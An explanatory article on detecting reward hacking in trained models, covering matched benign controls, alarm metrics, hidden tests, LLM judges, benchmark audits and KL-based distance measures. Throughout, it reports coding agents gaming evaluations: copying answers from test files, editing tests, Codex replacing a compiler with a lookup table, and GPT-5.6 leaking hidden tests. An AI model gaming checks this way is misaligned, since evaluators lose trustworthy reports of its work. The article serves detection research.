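# Telling reward hacking from real improvement with benign matched controls

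## What has to be told apart when a score rises?

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine-learning system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without becoming as good at the task as the score suggests. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. In another example, a robot places itself between the camera and the object it should grasp, and the model that scores it gives it undeserved credit. People and institutions do the same, as when universities reject their best applicants to look selective. The general observation is often called Goodhart's law.

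A score can rise because the system has improved or because it has found a flaw in the scoring, and the rise looks the same either way. Researchers therefore look for other measurable signs of reward hacking. Such a sign is worth little until someone has also tested it on harmless systems, especially matched controls, which are harmless systems that have changed about as much as the hacking ones.

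### A coding model and its tests

A language model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a model that writes computer programs, the situation is the programming task together with whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, developers let the policy act, score the result, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check called the verifier. For a coding model, the verifier can run each program against a set of tests and return 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise.

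The developers want programs that work on every input the task allows. The test result is only a proxy for this goal, since a program can pass the tests and still fail on inputs they leave out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls such a program an accepted error. An accepted error earns the same reward as a correct program, so training can reinforce either.

A loophole is the particular flaw that an exploit uses, and a coding model may be able to use several. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, describes agents whose submitted solutions read the answers from the test-case file, and agents that edit the test files so that the tests pass automatically.

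### Four outcomes, and drift

Training can raise or lower both the proxy score and the true goal score, independently of each other, which gives four outcomes. Behaviour can also change while both scores stay the same. The table below uses invented numbers for a model that initially passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and writes a fully correct program on 45.

| Outcome | Passes the tests | Fully correct | What may have happened |
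|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 50 → 70 | 45 → 65 | The model has learned to program better |
| Reward hacking | 50 → 95 | 45 → 38 | The model copies expected answers from the test file |
| Deterioration | 50 → 35 | 45 → 30 | Training has damaged the model |
| Hidden improvement | 50 → 42 | 45 → 52 | The programs are better, but the tests reject an unusual, valid output format |
| Benign drift | 50 → 50 | 45 → 45 | The model now prefers recursion to loops |

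Someone who watches only the pass rate cannot tell the first two rows apart, and would discard the model in the fourth. Benign drift draws less attention because neither score changes, but it is important for testing alarms because the policy has changed, possibly a lot, without causing harm. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports a small experiment with the word game Wordle in which the drifted policy matched its reference policy on the proxy (0.396 for both) and nearly matched it on the true goal (0.255 against 0.256).

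In practice, the two scores can differ much more than they do in the reward-hacking row. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Because the researchers planted the loophole and the model had seen examples of the exploit before reinforcement learning began, the result is evidence of how far the two scores can separate, but not of how often they do so in ordinary training.

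A policy is hacking in the strict sense if direct measurement shows that it gained on the proxy and lost on the true goal. Reward hacking is somewhat broader. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an exploit can be present from the beginning, or can raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. His example comes from a production system in which another model judged the reasons given for each finding. A revised prompt adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the pass rate for those reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

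### Hackable proxies and hacking policies

Skalse and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It is a definition about a pair of reward functions, and it applies before anyone has trained a model on either of them. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π collects on average under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

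J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the opposite way. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite order, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with these values, because leaving out the kitchen can create ties but never reverses a ranking.

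One pair of policies is enough to show that the coding model's test suite is hackable. The first policy writes correct programs that are too slow for the time limit on one of the tests. The second copies the answers out of the test file. The second scores higher on the tests, even though the first better serves the true goal.

This is true of almost any proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all policies, even those that choose actions at random, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two non-constant sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Finite sets of policies allow exceptions.

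Nearly every proxy is hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable reveals little about a particular model. The definition requires only that there be two policies where the one scoring higher on the proxy is worse on the true objective. Training may never reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

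Judging a single trained policy requires a baseline. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) use the policy just before a training update, and say the update induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also require that the proxy was reasonable to begin with, since a model that optimises the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly without having hacked anything. They count the result as hacking only if its true reward is below that of a chosen reference policy. Marklund and colleagues object that this reference policy can be chosen freely. A policy can fall below a very good reference policy and still be useful, and a single threshold does not distinguish a policy just below it from one far below.

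### When a policy improves and cheats at once

The choice of comparison matters most when a model has learned two things together. Suppose the coding model's results change during training as follows, again with invented numbers out of 100 tasks.

| Checkpoint | Passes the tests | Fully correct | Passes but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Early | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Late | 90 | 50 | 40 |
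| Final | 95 | 38 | 57 |

At the early checkpoint, the number of tasks passed has risen by 30. Half of that gain is real, and the other half comes from programs that pass the tests without working, so the model has both improved and hacked. At the late checkpoint, whether it has improved or hacked depends on the baseline. Compared with the start, the model passes more tests and writes more correct programs (50, up from 45). Compared with the early checkpoint, it passes more tests but writes fewer correct programs, which is reward hacking by the definition of Opryshko and colleagues. The two comparisons agree only at the final checkpoint.

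Moya and colleagues calculate the share of correct answers from p, the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). At the early checkpoint, that is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Training raises p but can also raise q. The share of correct answers grows as long as the effect of a higher p outweighs the effect of a higher q, and falls once it does not.

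In simulations of a simple one-step decision problem, the change in correctness depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness and reward both improved over the run. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

Sorting policies into hacking and benign by their total scores also works poorly for mixed cases. The early checkpoint would count as benign because its true score rose by a third, even though one in four of its accepted programs is wrong. If an alarm went off on it, the evaluator would record a false alarm, but someone who read the programs might well disagree. It is safer to ask how much of a gain is real, and to label individual programs as well as whole policies.

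### Measuring an alarm

A diagnostic is a measurable quantity proposed as a sign of reward hacking. For the coding model, it could be the share of programs that open the test file, or it could be behavioural distance, which is how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the trusted reference policy. The diagnostic gives each policy a number, and a number that crosses a set threshold raises an alarm.

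Sensitivity is the share of hacking policies that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign policies that do. An alarm that fires on 8 of 10 hacking policies and 1 of 10 benign ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Neither figure means much without the other, since an alarm that always fires has perfect sensitivity but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

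The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold. Suppose a diagnostic gives three hacking policies scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three benign policies scores of 6, 3 and 2. Flagging every score above 5 catches two of the three hacking policies and wrongly flags one benign policy. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three hacking policies and still flags only one benign policy.

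The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hacking policy gets a higher value than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. In the example, the hacking policy has the higher value in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would achieve 0.5.

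### Why the alarm needs a control

All of these figures depend on which benign policies the evaluator used. For example, an alarm might fire on all 10 hacking policies tested and on none of 10 benign policies that have barely moved from the reference policy. Its sensitivity would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero, so the diagnostic would look finished.

Now the evaluator finds 10 harmless policies that have changed as much as the hacking ones, and the alarm fires on 9 of them, a false-positive rate of 90%. The difference between 10 hacking policies flagged and 9 harmless ones is no evidence that the alarm detects hacking. Only one of the twenty policies failed to set it off, and that policy would be in the harmless group half the time even if the alarm had nothing to do with hacking.

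The first comparison went wrong because the hacking policies differed from the other group in two ways. They exploited a loophole, and they had also moved far from the reference policy. A diagnostic that responds only to that movement would separate the two groups perfectly. Matching the groups on distance from the reference policy removes this explanation. The problem arose in practice in the Wordle experiment, where none of the six diagnostics passed the author's test for being specific to hacking once the benign control had a similar statistical distance from the reference policy.

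Opryshko and colleagues built a similar small control for single training experiences instead of whole policies. In their grid game, an agent should push a box upwards, and a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. In the main version, chasing the bonus drives the box down. Their method, which discards experiences that it predicts will lead to worse behaviour, prevented this. They then made a version in which the agent could collect the same bonus and still push the box up. In that version, the method kept every experience, and the agent learned the same policy as one trained on the true reward. A filter that simply reacted to unexpected bonuses would have failed this second test.

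There is also a theoretical reason to check an alarm before believing it. Moya and colleagues consider a monitor with access to the full record of a training run: every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's probabilities and anything computable from them, which would include its distance from the reference policy. They compare a world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training leaves the same record. The monitor's detection rate in the second world must therefore equal its false-alarm rate in the first, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The proof covers monitors with no outside information about correctness, so a diagnostic can avoid this limit by using some, such as a rule that programs that read the test file are cheating, or a person's check of a sample of the accepted answers.

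## Can the true goal be measured directly?

The outside information that a monitor needs usually comes from a second measurement of the work. Evaluators can run extra tests that the model never saw, ask a person or another model to read the work, or grade the answers more carefully than in training. They also use this measurement to label policies "hacking" or "benign" when judging a diagnostic, so labeling errors distort the diagnostic's measured accuracy. Suppose an alarm fires on every policy that is truly hacking and on no benign one, but 2 of the 10 policies labeled "hacking" have actually improved. The alarm does not fire on those two, so its measured sensitivity is 80% instead of 100%.

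### Hidden tests

For code, evaluators can hold back some of the tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave 30 programming tasks to coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision). The tasks ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each came with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests, which the agents never saw, combined those features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test could require all three in one query. The specifications required such combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both sets of tests.

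The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out).

The agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests whichever model they used, so those scores were little help in telling which models were better. The held-out scores differed widely. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest had one. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three methods of searching for a better program. The trend may not hold elsewhere, since Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found more reward hacking among newer models in its own runs. Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The largest was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

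An earlier study by the same team reports hacking rates for individual models. Agents spent 100 steps either speeding up code for graphics processors (KernelBench) or improving algorithms (ALE-Bench), and saw only a public score. A run counted as hacking if the public score improved and a private score did not.

| Model | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
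| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The model with the highest hacking rate in one column has the lowest in the other. This is a reason not to treat a hacking rate as a fixed property of a model, although the ALE-Bench figures come from only 10 problems and have wide margins of error.

One of the widest gaps between visible and held-out test scores in *SpecBench* came from an obvious exploit. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked them up. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the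 visible tests.

Most gaps arose because programs failed to combine features. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. When the researchers inspected programs by hand, they found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare.

Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as gaming of the proxy, but some of their results suggest that it also reflects how hard the held-out tests are. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, the compiler gap rose by 25 points, and several others barely moved. An agent that still fails at combinations after seeing tests for them is probably not exploiting the absence of such tests. The researchers also tried a compiler that Claude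 Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimised for *SpecBench*. Its gap was 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs.

A gap of zero is not conclusive either, since a compiler that does not work at all fails both sets of tests equally. An evaluator who labeled policies by the gap alone would therefore count some incomplete work as hacking and some useless work as harmless.

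### A second model as judge

*EvilGenie* reports little benefit from held-out tests. Its researchers took 154 hard problems from programming contests and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10. Across three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The researchers read these solutions and judged that seven were reward hacking and three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

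The hidden tests also failed to catch three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed both sets. Some solutions with answers copied into the code failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to solutions that passed every test would have missed them.

A language model judge did better. It received the problem and the final code, and classified the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no hacks, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Nine problems were ambiguous because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. On these, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, but most of these cases were debatable.

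These results rest on only 12 hacks among 308 submissions, and according to the figures for each agent, only four of those hacks were on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. The researchers mainly reviewed solutions that at least one detector had flagged and spot-checked the rest, so a hack that got past every detector was probably not counted.

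Judges seem to do worse on longer tasks. *EvilGenie* cites an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, in which the judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs. If those error rates applied to all 789, the judge would catch 15 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs. About 70% of the runs it flagged would be honest, despite the low false-positive rate, because hacks were so rare.

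The two benchmarks' findings are compatible because their hidden tests and programs differ. *EvilGenie* took its hidden tests from the same set as the visible ones, so both have the same blind spots, and a heuristic that passes one part will often pass the other. *SpecBench* used hidden tests of a different kind from its visible ones. Code that opens the answer file is easy to recognise in a contest solution, which is one short file. In a database of 30,000 lines, the fault may be that two parts do not share information, and no single line looks suspicious.

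The judge looks for an illegitimate method, while the hidden tests check whether the program works. Hidden tests can show how much worse a program is than its score suggests, but an evaluator needs to look at the code to find out whether the agent exploited a loophole.

### Three ways to mark the same answer

School mathematics looks easier to mark, since each problem has one numerical answer. In a small experiment from June 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection. The prompt told the model to put its final answer between two tags, and in one run the reward depended only on this format. Over 100 steps, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060 by step 20 and to 0.025 by the end.

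Accuracy can still improve when the reward includes format. In another run, which weighted accuracy at 70% and format at 30%, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838.

Measuring accuracy automatically requires a program, called an extractor, that finds the answer in the model's written working. The researcher compared three extractors. The lenient one accepts a response if the correct number appears anywhere in it, the last-number extractor uses the last number, and the strict one uses only a number between the tags. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read 500 responses and identified the final answer in each. In an earlier check on 50 other responses, it agreed with the hand labels on 48, and both disagreements came from mistakes in the hand labels.

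| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 38.4% |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 26.6% |
| Strict tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 9.2% |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the extractor accepts. The judge marked 140 of the 500 responses (28%) as correct. The last-number extractor comes close to this figure. The lenient extractor gives credit for numbers in the working, and the strict one rejects most correct answers because the untrained model often leaves out the tags.

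The researcher then trained a separate model with each extractor as the reward, and compared the results under greedy and sampled decoding. In greedy decoding, the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. In sampled decoding, it chooses at random according to the probabilities, as it does during training.

| Reward used in training | Judge's accuracy, greedy | Last-number accuracy, sampled |
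|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Lenient | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Strict tag | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The model trained with the strict extractor ranks first in the greedy column but last of the three trained models in the sampled column. The last-number extractor was the most accurate, but training with it did not produce the best model in either column. The columns differ in how answers were marked as well as in decoding, so decoding may not explain the whole reversal. Decoding still has a large effect. When marked with the last-number extractor both times, the untrained model scored about 0.440 under greedy decoding and 0.265 under sampling.

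All of these runs used a single random seed, and the greedy comparison used a test set of only 50 problems, so one answer changes the accuracy by 0.02. The strict model beat the untrained model by one answer. The drop from 0.460 to 0.320 is only seven answers, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which extractor makes the best reward. The collapse under the format-only reward is much larger and appeared at every checkpoint, but we can't tell from one seed how reliably it would recur.

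Larger models raise similar problems. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that published comparisons often give the trained model many attempts at each problem but the original model only a few. Several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared when researchers used the same number of attempts, prompts and dataset versions for both models.

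### Scoring a run that cheated

Even when evaluators know that a model cheated, they have to decide how to count the cheating. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

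| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

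METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Undetected cheating would count as success under all three rules, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator is deciding whether to label a policy as hacking, the true goal is usually honest completion of the task, so the run counts as a failure. If the evaluator is measuring capability, the run doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly.

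### Tests that reject correct work

A direct measure can also be so strict that a real improvement looks like a loss. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model is given a description of each problem and must change the code to fix it. The change is then graded with hidden tests that were written for the original human fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

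The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforce details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests also cover two other bugs. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

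The 59.4% applies only to problems that the model often failed, where flawed tests are likely to be more common. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, compared with the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original human repair or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. When a test depends on an arbitrary name, a model that has memorized the original repair can pass while one that solves the problem independently fails, so a higher score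 may reflect memory rather than skill.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

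Some tests required details or features that the prompt had not specified, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed flawed tasks that the filter did not flag. The Decoder reports that some models also copied the correct solution from the project's history of code changes, which led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

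### What a direct measure needs

A direct measure has to be independent of the reward, because otherwise training can raise both scores through the same flaw. Hidden tests drawn from the same set as the visible ones are only partly independent, and a test whose answer the model has memorised is not independent at all. In the GSM8K experiment, the researcher used a separate judge for the final comparison because the last-number extractor would have favoured the model trained on it. A separate judge helps only if it does not share the weaknesses of the one used in training. Tu and colleagues also warn that small changes, such as the order of the options, can shift a judge's results by as much as the gains researchers report.

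The measure also needs enough detail to show the damage. Overall accuracy can hide a change in how a model fails. Tu and colleagues describe a test of factual questions in which the original Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning left only 63. On questions that both attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. The trained version therefore gave many more wrong answers, which a count of correct answers would not show. A graded score, like the one for the true goal in the Wordle experiment, can also reveal a partial loss that a pass-or-fail score would miss.

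Detecting a small loss in accuracy requires a large test set. Suppose two policies each answer about half the problems correctly, on separate sets of n problems. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about √(0.5/n). With 50 problems each, that is 10 percentage points, so a difference must be about 20 points to stand out clearly from chance. Detecting a 5-point loss with the same confidence takes about 800 problems each. Giving both policies the same problems usually reduces the number needed.

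Finally, evaluators need to know how often the measure is wrong in each direction. Let t be the true share of correct answers, a the share of wrong answers that the measure accepts, and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is

m = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a.

If a and b are known, the evaluator can solve for the true accuracy:

t = (m − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the lenient extractor in the GSM8K audit, a was 15.8%, b was 3.6% and m was 38.4%. The formula gives 28%, which matches the judge's count.

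If the error rates a and b are the same for two policies, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b). The errors shrink the difference but do not reverse it as long as a and b add up to less than 1. The main danger is that training changes the error rates. In the GSM8K run with the strict extractor as the reward, accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270 by that extractor, but only from 0.265 to 0.282 by the last-number extractor. Format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890 over the same run, so the strict extractor was rejecting fewer correct answers, and most of the apparent gain in mathematics came from the model using tags more often.

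An error rate measured on the reference policy may therefore be wrong for the trained policy. Evaluators have to estimate a and b again for each policy they compare, by checking separate samples of its accepted and rejected answers.

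## How far has a policy moved, and does distance reveal an exploit?

Re-estimating a grader's error rates for every new policy means checking a lot of work by hand. Measuring behavioural distance takes less work because it needs only the probabilities that two policies give to the same actions. Distance would help detect exploits if a policy usually had to change a great deal to exploit a loophole, and harmless training changed it less. Moya and colleagues prove that distance cannot always work, but it could still be useful in practice.

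### KL and chi-square divergence

The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision, let π(a) be the probability that the new policy gives to action a, and π₀(a) the probability that the reference policy gives to it. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π₀(a)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, over the actions the new policy takes. It is zero if the policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

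The chi-square divergence uses the same ratio without the logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1.

Suppose the reference coding model solves two-thirds of its tasks with a loop and one-third with recursion, and training reverses these proportions. The ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is 1/2 for a loop and 2 for recursion. The KL divergence is (1/3) log(1/2) + (2/3) log 2, or 0.23 nats, and the chi-square divergence is 0.5.

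Now suppose the reference model opens the answer file once in 1,000 tasks, and the new model opens it in half of them. The KL divergence is 2.76 nats, 12 times as large as before. The chi-square divergence is about 249, or 500 times as large as before. Chi-square reacts more strongly to actions that were rare under the reference policy because its penalty grows exponentially with the log ratio while the KL penalty grows linearly, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out in *Correlated Proxies*.

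Both formulas contain only probabilities. If the rare action were writing the program's comments in French, the two results would be exactly the same.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the policies. In the answer-file example, it is 0.69 nats with the reference policy first, instead of 2.76. Two policies therefore count as equally distant only if the evaluator measured both in the same direction.

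### The importance weight of an episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and it usually involves many decisions. Evaluators often have a log of episodes from the reference policy and want to know how the new policy would score. They can estimate this without running the new policy, by giving more weight to the logged episodes that it would be more likely to produce. The importance weight of an episode is

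w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action taken there. Chance events in the environment are equally likely under both policies, so their probabilities cancel. If the logged model chose recursion, then a loop, then recursion again, the weight of that episode is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.

The average weight over an endless log would be 1, because multiplying each episode's weight by its probability under the reference policy gives its probability under the new policy, and those probabilities add up to 1. This holds only if the reference policy can produce every episode that the new policy can. The variance of the weights is then the chi-square divergence between the two policies' distributions of whole episodes.

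### Effective sample size

When the weights are very unequal, a few episodes dominate the estimate. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give an equally precise one. To derive it, suppose the scores xᵢ are independent with variance σ², and treat the weights as fixed. The weighted average Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ has variance σ²Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of N scores has variance σ²/N. These are equal when

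N = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

and this N is the ESS. With n logged episodes, let m be the mean of the weights and v their variance (dividing by n). Then Σwᵢ = nm and Σwᵢ² = n(m² + v), so

ESS/n = m² / (m² + v).

If m = 1 and v = 20, the ESS share is 1/21, or about 0.048. If m = 0.1 and v is still 20, the share is 0.01/20.01, or about 0.0005. In a log of 10,000 episodes, the first policy has an ESS of about 476 and the second an ESS of about 5. Two policies matched on the variance of their weights can therefore differ almost a hundredfold in ESS.

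When m is close to 1, the ESS share is about 1/(1 + χ²), so it contains the same information as the chi-square divergence.

### Longer episodes

For one choice between a loop and recursion, the mean squared weight is 1 + χ² = 1.5. If an episode contains several such independent choices, their mean squared weights multiply, while their KL divergences add.

| Steps | Total KL (nats) | Mean squared weight | Expected ESS share |
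|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 4.6 | 3,325 | 0.03% |
| 50 | 11.6 | about 640 million | under 0.000001% |

The policy has changed by the same amount at each step in every row. To keep an ESS share of about 9% over 50 steps, the mean squared weight per step would have to be only about 1.05.

For a language model, every piece of text is a step. A mean squared weight of 1.01 per step would correspond to a slight change in style, but over 500 steps it reduces the ESS share to 0.7%. A low ESS may therefore mean only that the episodes are long. The effect is much smaller in short games such as Wordle, which allows six guesses, so the ESS values from the Wordle experiment are easier to interpret.

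### When the average weight is far below 1

In the 50-step example, the reference policy chooses recursion about 17 times per episode and the new policy about 33 times. In a log of 10,000 episodes from the reference policy, about one would contain 30 or more recursive choices. The new policy makes that many in about 87% of its episodes.

The expected weight is still 1, but most of that comes from episodes with enormous weights that are too rare to appear in the log, so the sample mean will usually be well below 1. A mean this low shows that the new policy often behaves in ways the log hardly covers.

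Chance alone rarely explains a large shortfall. With v = 20 and 10,000 episodes, the standard error of the mean is √(20/10,000), or 0.045, so a mean of 0.1 is 20 standard errors below 1. This calculation is rough, because if the largest weights are missing from the log, the variance estimated from it is too low.

The mean weight can reveal a change that doesn't affect the ESS. Suppose the reference policy never opens the answer file, and the new policy opens it at the start of 90% of its episodes but otherwise behaves the same. Every logged episode then has a weight of 0.1, so the variance is zero and the ESS share is 100%, just as they would be if the policy hadn't changed. The mean of 0.1 shows that 90% of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the log, but not whether that behaviour is harmful.

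### Polynomaly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built Polynomaly, an early test of distance as an alarm. They had found that the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly as models became larger. In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller models let the cars merge, but larger models stopped them on the ramp so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

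The researchers trained models of many sizes on flawed proxies in this simulation, a second traffic simulation with a bottleneck, and an epidemic simulation where the policy set the level of social distancing. One researcher labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. Each detector also received a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized model whose performance people had verified as acceptable but not optimal.

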